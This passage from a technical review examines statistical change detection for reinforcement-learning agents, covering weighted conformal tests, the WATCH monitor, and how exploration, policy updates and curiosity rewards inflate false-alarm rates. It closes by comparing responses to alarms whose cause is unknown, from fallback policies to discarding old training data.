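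Their remedy fits a smooth curve to the weighted scores and computes the p-value from the curve's tail. It found 35% of the anomalies in the breast cancer data. They acknowledge that it gives up the exact guarantee for small samples. Near the table's edge, it would also have to extrapolate the tail from about ten scores.

The weights are also clipped at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which raises N_eff but makes the density ratio wrong. If the engineer computed those percentiles from the calibration set alone, the ten edge transitions would get the same weight as all the others, and the correction would disappear.

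### Two classifiers in place of a forward model

The same classifier can serve a different purpose when paired with a second one that also takes the next state as input. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) train an agent in one environment for use in another with different dynamics. Their method uses classifiers to distinguish transitions from the two environments and penalises the agent for transitions characteristic of the training environment. It needs no explicit model of the dynamics.

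For change detection, let N and N* be the numbers of calibration and deployment transitions. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transition comes from deployment are

- (N*/N) × (d*/d), given s and a
- (N*/N) × (d*/d) × (P₁/P₀), given s, a and s'.

Subtracting the log of the first odds from the log of the second gives log(P₁/P₀), the log-ratio of the new transition law to the old one. The unfamiliarity of the state and action changes both odds by the same factor, so it cancels.

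Suppose a box near the table's edge used to topple left and right equally often and now topples right 80% of the time. The calibration data has 10 transitions from this state and action, 5 of them to the right, and the deployment data has 500, 400 of them to the right. The odds that a transition came from deployment rather than calibration are 500/10 = 50 given the state and action, and 400/5 = 80 given that the box also fell to the right. The difference in log-odds is log(80/50) = log 1.6, or about 0.47, which equals log(0.8/0.5), the log ratio of the new probability of falling right to the old one. If the transition law had not changed, about 250 of the deployment transitions would have gone right, so both odds would be 50 and the difference would be zero.

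Those figures assume that the ten calibration boxes split evenly. If only three had gone right, the second odds on unchanged dynamics would be 250/3, or 83, and the difference 0.51, slightly more than the real change produced. By chance, three or fewer of the ten would go right 17% of the time. Classifier errors matter too, because the method subtracts two large numbers. If the first classifier output 0.969 instead of 0.980 near the edge, that alone would create a difference of 0.47. The identity therefore removes the effect of unfamiliarity only up to estimation error, which is largest where there is little calibration data.

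### Hu and Lei's test

Hu and Lei combine the two ideas. Their score is the ratio P₀/P₁, estimated with two classifiers, and they rank it with density-ratio weights. They rank each of K new observations against its own separate batch of m calibration observations, which keeps the K ranks independent. Each weighted rank U lies between 0 and 1. It averages 1/2 if the relation is unchanged and, with good estimates, less than 1/2 if it has changed. The test statistic is

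T = √(12K) × (1/2 − average of U),

and the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when T exceeds 1.645. With K = 100, the average rank has to fall below about 0.45.

An inaccurate score only weakens this test, but an inaccurate density ratio makes it invalid. In one simulation, Hu and Lei shifted the means of four of the five inputs by one standard deviation without changing the relation between inputs and response, so a valid test should reject in 5% of runs. The table gives the rejection rates over 1,000 runs with m = 50.

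| New observations | Random forest score, true ratio | Random forest score and ratio | Logistic regression score and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.9% | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| 500 | 5.5% | 41.7% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 69.0% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.6% | 100% | 5.7% |

More data made the random forest's false alarms more frequent, even though its weights became more accurate. As the number of ranked observations K grew from 38 to 588, the test gained enough power to detect a bias it had previously missed. Logistic regression did well partly because it has exactly the right form for this simulation. When the response also shifted by half a standard deviation of the noise, the logistic version detected the change in 75% of runs with 200 new observations and 98% with 500.

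A rejection can therefore mean either that the relation has changed or that the density ratio is wrong. Hu and Lei also met this problem with real data, measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, which they divided into two groups by air speed. With m = 5, the median p-value was practically zero when logistic regression supplied the ratios and 0.41 when a neural network did. They trusted the network because it misclassified 8% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for logistic regression. This is a sensible way to choose between two classifiers, but the error rate is an imperfect guide to the accuracy of the weights. A classifier can choose the right class and still give poor probabilities, and when two samples overlap completely, even the best possible classifier is wrong half the time.

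*De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (Chen and Lei, 2024) presents a test that can use a less accurate estimate of the ratio. The test adds a correction term that cancels the leading effect of errors in the ratio, so that what remains depends on products of errors. The errors then only need to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is roughly 0.1 at n = 10,000. An uncorrected test would need an error of about 0.01 at the same sample size.

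Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, pool the samples and repeatedly reassign observations to the two groups instead of weighting individual scores. They choose each reassignment with a probability that depends on the density ratios. If the null hypothesis holds and the ratio is correct, the real grouping is statistically indistinguishable from the reassigned ones, so the test is exactly valid for any sample size and any test statistic. When the ratio is estimated, they prove a bound on how much its error can raise the false alarm rate. They chose permutation over resampling by weight because resampling usually leaves a much smaller effective sample and a weaker test.

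### WATCH and evidence that builds up

All of these tests judge a finished batch of data, but a deployed agent needs a decision at every step. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, turn weighted p-values into a running monitor by betting against the null hypothesis. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. WATCH spreads its wealth over the three bets and moves it between them over time. If the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitor runs. A bet on small p-values multiplies the wealth by 1.49 whenever p is 0.01, so twelve such steps in a row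 are enough to trigger it.

WATCH runs a second monitor that uses only the inputs and measures how far each is from its nearest neighbours in earlier data. When this monitor detects a shift, the main one starts estimating density ratios and reweighting its calibration scores. WATCH diagnoses concept shift if only the main monitor raises an alarm, and a covariate shift too extreme to correct for if both do.

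Prinster and colleagues tested this on prediction tasks without an agent. In a medical-spending dataset, they changed the mix of patients after the first 500 of 3,000 observations without harming the predictions. Over 200 runs, an unweighted monitor raised unnecessary alarms on average, and WATCH did not. With photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when they brightened a minority of the images slightly or 60% moderately, but it did when they brightened 70% severely.

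In tests that changed the relation between inputs and outputs, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the change in three datasets. A method that tracks how often prediction intervals miss the true value took 537, 603 and 803 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. WATCH's advantage mostly disappeared under a looser criterion that allows one false alarm per 20,000 observations on average. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 observations, and the other method took 111, 154 and 193. Unweighted monitors were as fast as WATCH in these tests, but the inputs had probably not shifted enough for WATCH's reweighting to start, so the results are weak evidence about how much weighting delays detection.

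WATCH's null hypothesis is joint, like that of Hu and Lei's test. Prinster and colleagues show this with an artificial example in which the inputs shift in a way that logistic regression cannot represent. When WATCH used logistic regression to estimate the density ratio, it raised an alarm even though the relation had not changed. When it used a neural network instead, it adapted to the shift and raised no alarm.

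Diagnosis is a bigger problem for a robot. A change in dynamics usually changes the states an agent visits, so both monitors would tend to raise an alarm and WATCH would report a covariate shift. WATCH's input monitor works much like the nearest-neighbour detector that reacted to Haider and colleagues' heavy box, so it would probably react too.

### Dependence between successive steps

The p-values also have to be independent, which is hard to ensure when each of an agent's transitions starts where the last one ended. The first four versions of the WATCH paper left a necessary condition out of the main theorem. The fifth adds that each observation may depend on the set of earlier observations but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with only three observations. Each p-value is exactly uniform, but the second helps to predict the third, so a bettor can gain 8.3%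 on average from a bet even though the null hypothesis is true. The paper's experiments are unaffected because their observations are independent.

An agent's transitions violate the condition because the next state and action depend specifically on the latest transition. Suppose a region accounts for 2% of deployment steps and has the largest clean errors. With perfect weights, the p-values there lie between 0 and 0.02. Twelve consecutive steps in the region would multiply a bet on small p-values by about 120, enough to raise a false alarm at a threshold of 100 even though the transition law is unchanged.

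Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that using one fixed calibration set for every step adds some dependence even when the observations are independent. Their guarantee therefore requires either fresh calibration data for each new observation or a calibration set large enough to reproduce the true distribution of scores.

### Weights from known action probabilities

Treating a whole episode as one observation avoids the dependence between its steps and may also remove the need to estimate a density ratio. This approach is based on *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), an earlier paper by Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, which shows that each observation should be weighted by the probability that it was the new one, given the pooled data without their order. The result holds for any joint distribution, although the weights are usually impossible to calculate.

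For an agent with recorded action probabilities, it can be simple. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. Suppose the starting states come from the same distribution as before. Under the null hypothesis, the transition probabilities for a given episode are then the same before and after deployment, so they cancel from the ratio. If π is the policy that produced the calibration episodes and π* the deployment policy, the weight is

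w = Π π*(a|s)/π(a|s),

with the product taken over the steps of the episode. The engineer knows both policies and can calculate this exactly. A significant p-value then points to the transition law, or to a change in the starting states, and no longer to a poor classifier. The box that starts near the edge of the table would still break the assumption.

Weighting again reduces the effective sample size. Suppose there are two actions, which the calibration policy chose with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the exploring policy chooses equally often. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.56 or by 5. The expected square of that factor is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 = 2.78, and each step divides the effective sample size by roughly that amount. After five steps, 1,000 calibration episodes count as about 6, and after twenty, as practically none. The method is therefore realistic only if the agent departs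 from its usual policy slightly or on only a few steps per episode. It also fails if the calibration policy is deterministic, because any other action had probability zero, which makes the ratio infinite. An engineer who expects the agent to explore would need to randomise some actions while collecting the calibration data and record their probabilities.

### Regions without calibration data

The difficulties with weights are most severe when the ratio is infinite, which happens when the agent enters a region where the calibration set could have no transitions. The new transition's weight is then far larger than all the others combined, so the weighted p-value is close to 1 for any residual, and a test that uses the exact ratio never raises an alarm there. A ratio estimated with a classifier is finite because the classifier extrapolates, so the p-value depends on how it extrapolates.

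Prinster and colleagues deliberately designed WATCH to raise an alarm, rather than stay silent, when the new weight is so large that the prediction set would include every possible response. In that case, WATCH switches to a p-value that leaves the new weight out of the numerator and is therefore close to zero. This is reasonable for a monitor that should report when predictions have become useless, but the alarm then concerns coverage and gives no information about the transition law.

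Bordino and Berrett remark that testing becomes easier when one sample contains values that the other cannot. Their hypothesis concerns the joint distribution of inputs and responses, so a single such value refutes it. But an agent may encounter such a value only because it has reached a new state, even if the transition law has not changed.

Hu and Lei took a third approach in their simulations and removed observations whose density ratio was below 1/100 or above 100. A detector could do the same. With equal sample sizes, the upper limit excludes every state-action pair that the classifier assigns to deployment with a probability above 99%. The detector could still test the null hypothesis on the remaining transitions and would report the excluded ones as undecided.

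## False alarms when the agent explores or keeps learning

Most forward-model detectors use none of these corrections. They have one threshold, set on data from one policy, so their false-alarm rate depends on which states the agent visits.

### The false-alarm rate at deployment

Divide the state-action pairs into regions. Let d(r) be the share of calibration steps that fall in region r, d*(r) the share at deployment, and α(r) the region's false-alarm rate. If the transition law hasn't changed and the errors inside each region keep the same distribution, the false-alarm rate at deployment is

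α* = Σ d*(r) α(r).

Calibration sets the overall false-alarm rate only for the mix of states visited during calibration. Suppose the agent spends 99% of its calibration steps in familiar states, where 0.5% of steps cause a false alarm, and 1% in rare states, where 50.5% do. The overall rate is then 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50.5% = 1%. If the agent later explores and spends 30% of its steps in the rare states, the rate rises to 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 50.5% = 15.5%, even though the environment, model and threshold are the same.

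In terms of the density ratio w(r) = d*(r)/d(r), the same sum is

α* = α + Cov(w, α(r)),

where α is the calibrated rate and the covariance is over calibration steps. Exploration therefore costs nothing if the agent only moves its time between regions with equal false-alarm rates. It is expensive when the agent favours the regions where the model is worst. The rate can never exceed α times the largest density ratio, which is 30% in the example. But if the agent enters a region with no calibration steps, that ratio is infinite and the bound is useless.

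Raising the threshold is a poor remedy because it hides real faults. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in familiar states and 4.2 in rare ones. A threshold of 2.8 then gives the rates above. Bringing the explorer's false-alarm rate back to 1% would require a threshold of about 9.0. A fault that moves familiar outcomes by 4.1 standard deviations would trigger the alarm on 90% of steps at the old threshold, but on fewer than one step in a million at the new one.

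Giving each state-action pair its own test makes the false-alarm bound independent of the visitation distribution. *DARLING* (2026) proves such a bound for an agent that learns in a changing environment. Its tests compare each monitored pair only with earlier visits to the same pair, and the chance of any false alarm before a change is at most

H d² (A + 1) δ.

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, d the number of pairs monitored at each step, A the number of actions, and δ the false-alarm probability of a single test. With H = 10, d = 20 and A = 4, the multiplier is 20,000, so keeping the total false-alarm probability to 1% requires a δ of one in two million. Such strict tests need many visits to each pair before they can detect anything.

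### How often an alarm is right

The rise from 1% to 15.5% matters more when real shifts are rare. Suppose that at a given step there is a 1% chance that the dynamics have shifted, and that the detector fires on 90% of steps after a shift. At the calibrated false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is right is

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 48%.

For the explorer the last factor is 0.155, and the probability falls to 5.5%.

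That figure combines alarms of very different reliability. Suppose a shift doesn't change how often the agent visits each region, and the detection rate is 90% everywhere. Then about 65% of alarms in familiar states are correct, compared with about 2% in rare states. About 94% of the explorer's alarms come from the rare states. An operator who sees only that an alarm has fired will soon learn to ignore all of them, including the few that deserve attention.

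Existing detectors can do worse than this even without exploration. In their lunar lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues also measured the share of clean steps each detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones. The best of the eight detectors, PEDM, flagged 37.8% of clean steps on average. At that rate, with the same 1% chance of a shift, only about 2.5% of alarms would be right.

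### Runs of false alarms

The per-step false-alarm rate poorly predicts how many episodes will contain a false alarm. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 1% of steps, 99.3% of 500-step episodes would have at least one. If the same number of false alarms came in unbroken runs of 50 steps, at least 90% of episodes would have none.

False alarms from thin coverage tend to come in runs. The coverage error depends on the state and action, and successive states are usually close together, so a model that is wrong at one step is likely to be wrong at the next. The explorer spends about 150 steps of a 500-step episode in rare states. If those steps are split into three visits of 50, each visit produces about 25 false alarms, which look to an operator like a lasting fault.

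For the same reason, waiting for several alarms in a row doesn't help much. When the model's error stays above the threshold, five false alarms in a row are about as likely as one. If false alarms were independent, each with a 1% probability, the chance of five in a row would be one in ten billion.

Evaluating a detector on an exploring agent therefore requires both the share of steps with a false alarm and the number of separate runs of consecutive false alarms per episode. Mittag and colleagues already merge each unbroken run of alarms into a single detection when they measure how well alarms match the faulty interval, but they calculate false-alarm rates per step.

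### Exploration, policy updates and new starting conditions

An agent can reach states with little training data by exploring deliberately, by updating its policy, or by starting somewhere new. What the engineer knows about the change differs in each case.

An exploring agent tries actions that its usual policy would not choose. These actions lead to unusual states, often for a short time. The agent's software can record when it is exploring and the probability of each action. An engineer can therefore collect calibration data under the same exploration rule, or at least calculate exact weights for short episodes.

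When a policy keeps updating, its visitation distribution drifts and the calibration set gradually stops being representative. This doesn't happen at any single step, and the agent may never return to its old routes.

New starting conditions change the states from the first step, even if the policy is frozen, and this change doesn't appear in the record of action probabilities. Haider and colleagues' ordinary box near the table's edge is an example, and their AUROC of 0.77 allows a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If the scores for ordinary and unusual starting positions were Gaussian with equal spread, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the ordinary scores would flag about 10% of steps in the unusual episodes. Squared errors are usually skewed, so the true rate could be quite different. A new task brings both new starting conditions and a new policy.

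### Curiosity rewards

Some agents explore because they are rewarded for it. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using the forward model's prediction error as the reward. Such an agent learns to maximise the same quantity that the detector compares with its threshold. It will therefore seek out regions with a high false-alarm rate, which makes the covariance in the formula large.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested how agents behave under such rewards in a grid of 900 cells, each of which showed a pattern of 200 binary pixels. The patterns in one half of the grid were fixed, while those in the other half were redrawn at random on each visit, so no model could learn them. A network was trained over 35,000 steps to predict the pattern from the cell's position.

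The agent rewarded for raw prediction error abandoned the predictable half within the first few thousand steps. Its model's final average error on the predictable cells was 7.11, about the same as guessing one half for every pixel. The final error for an agent that moved at random was 2.35.

Bhaskara and Wang therefore subtract an estimate of the error that would remain after training. A second network learns this estimate alongside the model. The reward is then high only where the model can still improve. With this reward, the final error fell to 1.86, and the agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the predictable half, compared with 43% for random movement.

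This better reward may well be worse for a change detector. An agent that seeks reducible error goes where the model lacks data, and the detector's calibration allows for noise but mostly not for coverage error. If such an agent spent 70% of its steps in the rare states of the earlier example, the detector's false-alarm rate would be 35.5%.

Bhaskara and Wang did not run a change detector, so this remains an inference. Their model also kept learning, which reduced both the error and the reward wherever the agent stayed. The error would remain if the forward model were frozen. But curiosity could also help detect a real shift sooner, because the agent would keep returning to the places where its predictions had started to fail.

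### Forward models that trail a changing policy

Training the forward model alongside the policy should reduce coverage error, but the policy may keep reaching situations that the data covers poorly. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in MBPO, which trains a forward model on data from all past policies and uses it to generate practice data for the current one. The model's error was higher on data from the current policy than on the whole history.

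The model might not have finished learning the latest data. To check, Wang and colleagues saved the model and its data at several points, trained each saved model to convergence, and tested it on newly generated transitions. They also tested their own method, PDML, which gives more weight to data from policies similar to the current one. The table shows average one-step errors over eight seeds for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker.

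| Steps of experience | MBPO | MBPO's model after convergence | PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.022 | 0.946 | 0.673 |
| 60,000 | 0.471 | 0.328 | 0.207 |
| 80,000 | 0.563 | 0.317 | 0.128 |
| 100,000 | 0.302 | 0.272 | 0.134 |

At 100,000 steps, training to convergence reduced the error by only 10%. Wang and colleagues concluded that unfinished training was not the main cause. The result at 80,000 steps is less clear, since training to convergence reduced the error by 44% there.

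The remaining error doesn't all come from missing data, either. PDML collects no extra data, yet its error at 100,000 steps was half that of the converged model. This suggests that much of the network's limited capacity went to fitting transitions from old policies. The comparison isn't exact, because PDML also trained a different policy, which visited different states. Either way, a threshold based on errors over the whole history would be too low for the current policy. The study did not include an alarm, so it gives no false-alarm rates.

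### False changes under varying gaits

A newer study, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026), does count false alarms while behaviour varies. Its agent needs a change detector because it stores a separate set of policies for each set of physical conditions. The detector fits a linear model that predicts the change of state from the current state and action, then runs a form of CUSUM on the model's standardised errors.

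They tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 40 scripted episodes in each of three environments that differed in gravity, friction and wind. Every four episodes, the runner switched between nearly standing still, moving at random and moving its joints rhythmically. Each test had two changes in physics and many changes in behaviour.

Over 30 seeds, the detector confirmed an average of 26.3 changes per test, 24.5 of them while the physics stayed the same. The threshold was supposed to allow one false alarm per 100 million steps. If every episode ran for HalfCheetah's usual 1,000 steps, the detector raised one about every 4,900 steps.

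The detector still confirmed 16.2 changes when the runner kept one fixed gait throughout, so varying behaviour was not the only cause. A linear model is a crude description of a body whose feet keep hitting the ground, but Vicco Zarate and Vicco say that they did not isolate the cause. The detector already worked badly with a fixed gait, and comparing the two conditions suggests that changing the gait added about ten confirmed changes.

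The detector declared these false changes even though it has a check meant to catch unfamiliar states. After an alarm, it collects more transitions and fits a new model to them. If the old model predicts them almost as well as the new one does, the detector treats the alarm as a gap in coverage and adds the transitions to the old model's data. Otherwise it declares a change. But a model that extrapolates badly into a new region will also predict the new transitions much worse than one fitted to them, so the check can dismiss only alarms caused by small coverage errors.

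On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, a similar detector did much better with an agent that was actually learning. It confirmed an average of 1.3 changes in the first 500 training episodes, before the physics changed, so all of these were false alarms.

For HalfCheetah, Vicco Zarate and Vicco replaced the detector with a fixed probe. At the end of each episode, they reset the simulation, played the same 64 actions and compared the response with earlier ones. The states visited during the test therefore don't depend on the agent's policy, so exploration can't raise the false-alarm rate. On 29 of 30 seeds of the scripted test, the probe found both changes and raised no false alarms. During the first phase of real training, it reported no changes in any of 20 runs, although the agent was learning throughout. The method requires an environment that the engineer can reset, which rules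 out many working robots.

### A rolling baseline

A detector can also compare the current error with recent errors instead of a fixed calibration set. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) adds such a detector to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a compressed model of its environment and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. During training, DreamerV3 already calculates a dynamics loss, which measures how far the model's predicted internal state differs from its estimate after the actual observation. Yang first tried a surprise score on fresh transitions but found it too weak and noisy.

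The detector reads the loss once every 100 frames. It subtracts the mean of a trailing window of 100 earlier values and divides by their standard deviation, leaving a gap of five values before the current one. The result, z, goes into a CUSUM test:

S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5), with an alarm when S exceeds 8.

Yang trained a simulated walking agent for 150,000 frames, until its performance had settled, and later doubled gravity. In three seeds, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no earlier false alarms.

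The speed is impressive, but the evidence on false alarms is limited. All three seeds started from the same trained agent. If these runs followed the schedule of Yang's other experiments, each had 40,000 frames before the change, for a total of 120,000. Even if all those frames were independent, seeing no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of one per 40,000 frames. Yang also notes that the detector assumes the agent's learning has roughly converged.

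After an alarm, the agent discards all but the most recent 10,000 of its roughly 150,000 stored transitions and keeps its networks. To measure the effect of this response, Yang triggered it at the known time of the change. Under doubled gravity, the average return from 30,000 to 90,000 frames after the change was 459, compared with 256 for an agent that kept its old data. With motors at half strength, the returns were 467 and 173. Resetting the dynamics model instead gave nearly the same returns in this period, 441 under doubled gravity and 440 with the weaker motors, but recovery was slower. When the detector itself triggered the response under doubled gravity, the average return was still about 203 higher than for the agent that kept its old data.

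At 1.5 times normal gravity, the agent that kept its old data recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded it levelled off at about 716, because much of the old experience was still useful. After a false alarm, all of it would still be useful. Discarding it would also leave less data on regions the agent had not visited recently, so one false alarm could make later ones more likely, though Yang did not test this.

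### Slow learning and sudden entry

The rolling baseline handles slow learning because the window moves with the loss. The loss usually falls as the model improves, which makes z negative and keeps S near zero. A slow rise in the loss also has little effect. The window's centre lies about 55 values back, so if the loss rises by c noise standard deviations per value, the current value is about 55c noise standard deviations above the window's mean. After accounting for the extra spread that the trend adds to the window, z averages less than 0.5 as long as the loss rises by less than about one noise standard deviation per 10,000 frames. By the same calculation, the detector would probably miss a worn joint if the wear raised the loss that slowly.

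Sudden entry into a new region can cause a false alarm. If it raises the loss by three standard deviations, S grows by about 2.5 per value and passes the alarm threshold of 8 at the fourth value, after 400 frames. A change in gravity that raised the loss by the same amount would cause an alarm at the same time, because the baseline has adapted to the agent's past, which included neither event.

A short visit may end before S reaches the threshold, and training batches that mix new transitions with stored ones may dilute its effect. But if the agent stays, the detector fires. If the agent leaves for more than about 10,000 frames and then returns, the window no longer contains the earlier visit, and the detector can fire again unless the model has learned the region in the meantime.

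Frequent exploration causes a different problem: it makes a detector with a rolling baseline less sensitive to faults, even in familiar states. If the agent spends 30% of its time where the loss is four standard deviations higher, those values enter the baseline and roughly double its spread. A real shift of three of the original standard deviations then raises z by only 1.4 on average, and detection takes about 900 frames instead of 400.

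In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) built a detector on DreamerV2 that compares the surprise of each new observation with a limit calculated from the model's own predictions, rather than with a hand-set threshold. For a fully trained agent in an unchanged grid world, the false-alarm rate was at most about one in a million steps. Early in training, the same rule flagged every new observation because the model could not yet predict anything well. The limit is only as reliable as the model, and an exploring agent may repeatedly enter regions where the model is as poor as it was early in training.

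### Benchmarks with an exploring agent

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often a neural forward-model detector raises false alarms while an agent explores an unchanged environment. In the lunar lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues used one frozen policy for every run, clean or faulty. In their November comparison, they also tested each detector only with the policy it was fitted to. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured false alarms with a trained policy in its original environment. The 2025 version of *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* added Atari games and simulated robots, and tested detection by changing those environments.

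Other benchmarks do require exploration but focus on real changes. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), every change-detection task pairs an original environment with a changed one, and the agent has to report when the change occurred. The agent can answer too early, but no task has "nothing changed" as its right answer.

*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests how well agents based on language models explore an environment and notice when its rules change. The agents' main failure was missing real changes, and the changes they did report were mostly correct. In 36.3% of the eligible episodes, the agents gave the same description of the environment before and after the change. For GPT-6-Luna, the share was 65.6%. These agents form explicit hypotheses about the rules instead of comparing a residual with a threshold, so the result does not carry over to forward-model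 detectors.

Vicco Zarate and Vicco's experiments with scripted gaits come closest to the missing test, but they used a linear model and did not measure coverage. A direct test would be easy to run in simulation. An engineer could freeze a neural forward model and its threshold, keep the physics unchanged, and have the policy take random actions on 0%, 10% and 30% of steps. Recording the distance from each step to the nearest training transition would show how much of the rise in false alarms comes from regions with sparse training data.

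## Responses to an alarm whose cause is unknown

An exploring agent will get alarms from both sparse training data and changed dynamics, and it has to respond before anyone knows which one caused a given alarm. For the first few seconds, the best response often doesn't depend on the cause. The policy is usually trained on the same experience as the forward model, so its choices are suspect wherever the model predicts badly. Domberg and Schildbach state this assumption explicitly in their 2026 paper. An arm that is about to push a box at an unfamiliar speed should probably slow down, whether or not the friction has changed.

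The cause of an alarm matters more for later decisions than for the immediate response. If the training data was sparse, the model's predictions elsewhere are as good as before, but a change in dynamics may have made them worse everywhere. The cause affects the remedy least where the agent has no recordings at all, which is also the case where the two-worlds argument shows that the cause can't be determined. There is no old data to discard, and the same new data would fill the gap or let the model learn a changed law. Knowing the cause would still be useful, because a change that appears in one place today may spread.

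Some detectors raise an alarm without identifying its cause. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) trains a policy with a guaranteed bound on its expected cost in environments like those of training, and raises an alarm if the policy violates that bound during deployment. The alarm should therefore respond to denser obstacles but not to harmless changes in lighting. This criterion is sensible for deciding whether to stop a robot, but it detects a problem only after the robot has performed badly.

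### What each response costs

| Response | Cost if training data was thin | Cost if the dynamics changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a supervisor | The supervisor's time | The supervisor's time |
| Fall back to a safe policy | Slower work in that region | Slower work, and the safe policy may fail too |
| Collect more data | Time, and the risk of acting where predictions are poor | The same, but possibly everywhere |
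| Retrain on old and new data together | Computing time | The old data pulls the model towards the old law |
| Discard the old data and retrain | Valid data lost and new gaps created | Time to relearn, and any old data that was still useful |

Asking a supervisor for help can be right whether the cause is sparse training data or changed dynamics, because a supervisor can demonstrate what to do in an unfamiliar position and can also repair a worn joint. A fallback can also be right in both cases, provided that it does not rely on the suspect prediction. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) describes a robot that moves among other agents. When a detector flags their behaviour as abnormal, the robot switches from its normal planner to one based on reachable sets, which contain every position the other agents could reach. These sets depend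 on assumed limits, such as a top speed, and changed dynamics can violate those limits.

Discarding old data is right only if the dynamics have changed. Suppose the engineer has recorded 1,000 pushes at speed 0.5, and friction then falls to a tenth of its earlier value. After 100 new pushes, the box slides 2.5 units, but the average over all the recordings is only 0.45. Dropping the old data corrects this at once. If friction has not changed, dropping the old data does little harm at speed 0.5, where 100 pushes remain, but it leaves the model with no data at any speed the agent has not tried again.

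Let q be the probability that an alarm comes from a shift, B the benefit of discarding the data if it does, and C the cost if it doesn't. Discarding pays only when

q/(1 − q) > C/B.

B would have to be more than 17 times C for the exploring agent whose alarms are right 5.5% of the time. Even after a real shift, an agent may recover better if it keeps its old data, as Yang's walker did when gravity rose by only 50%.

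Domberg and Schildbach built an agent that discards all earlier transitions after every alarm. It raises an alarm when its prediction error for observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from a rolling mean. It then retrains its forward model and policy on new transitions while it keeps operating. When the researchers cut the speed of the actuators in one leg of a simulated four-legged robot to a third, the robot walked steadily again after about 5,000 time steps, or four minutes. A model car moved from simulation to a real track needed about eight minutes to drive stably and crashed during that time.

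The paper's best argument for discarding old data after an alarm is an experiment in which the car drove with socks on its rear wheels. A car that kept learning from its old data might have taken corners too fast for longer. But every alarm in the paper's experiments followed a real change, so the results do not show how much harm a needless discard would do.

Domberg and Schildbach also point out that the right response depends on whether help is available. An inspection robot with a damaged joint in a factory may only need to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments could damage the robot or nearby equipment. No mechanic can reach a rover on another planet, so it must keep adapting, even at some risk.

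### One detector for both causes

A single alarm for both causes is appealing if the immediate response to each is the same. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues argue for this approach in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They use the term state-based out-of-distribution execution when training data is thin, and environment-based when the dynamics have changed. They say each earlier detector covered only one of the two, which leaves a safety-critical system exposed to the other.

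Prashant and colleagues' detector is an ensemble of five conditional variational autoencoders. Each network receives the current state and the next state, compresses the next state into a small code, and reconstructs it from that code and the current state. A forward model, by contrast, has to predict the next state without receiving it as input. The detector's score is the squared reconstruction error, which they expect to be high for any transition that was rare in training, whatever made it rare.

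They tested the detector in four simulated environments, with 2,000 episodes in each. Nothing had changed in 1,000 of these episodes. They randomly perturbed the agent's actions in 500 and altered physical parameters such as gravity or mass in the other 500. The table compares their detector's AUROCs with PEDM's.

| Environment | State-based | Environment-based | PEDM, environment-based |
|---|---|---|---|
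| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.762 | 0.648 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.691 |

One score can evidently respond to both causes, but the state-based column is hard to interpret because it mixes the effects of sparse training data and aleatoric noise. To label the steps in unchanged episodes, Prashant and colleagues contrasted often-visited states that had predictable outcomes with rarely visited states that had highly random ones. A detector that measures uncertainty in the agent's estimate of future reward did about as well on this column in LunarLander (0.850) and better in Pendulum (0.823).

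An alarm at a rare state in an unchanged episode counts as a correct detection in the state-based column but apparently as a false positive in the environment-based column, because Prashant and colleagues took their false positives there from the unchanged episodes and describe no exemption for rare states. Suppose that rare states make up 10% of unchanged steps, and that a detector gives one high score to all rare states and all changed steps and a low score to everything else. Its state-based AUROC is 1, but its environment-based AUROC is 0.95 because the rare states tie with the changed steps. Some of the gap between 0.852 and 0.762 may come from this scoring rather than from a real difference in difficulty.

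The comparison has no state-based result for PEDM because Prashant and colleagues thought it inappropriate to test a model on something it was not meant to do. Their claim that probabilistic dynamics models do not recognise unfamiliar states is too strong, since PEDM did react to the ordinary box near the table's edge.

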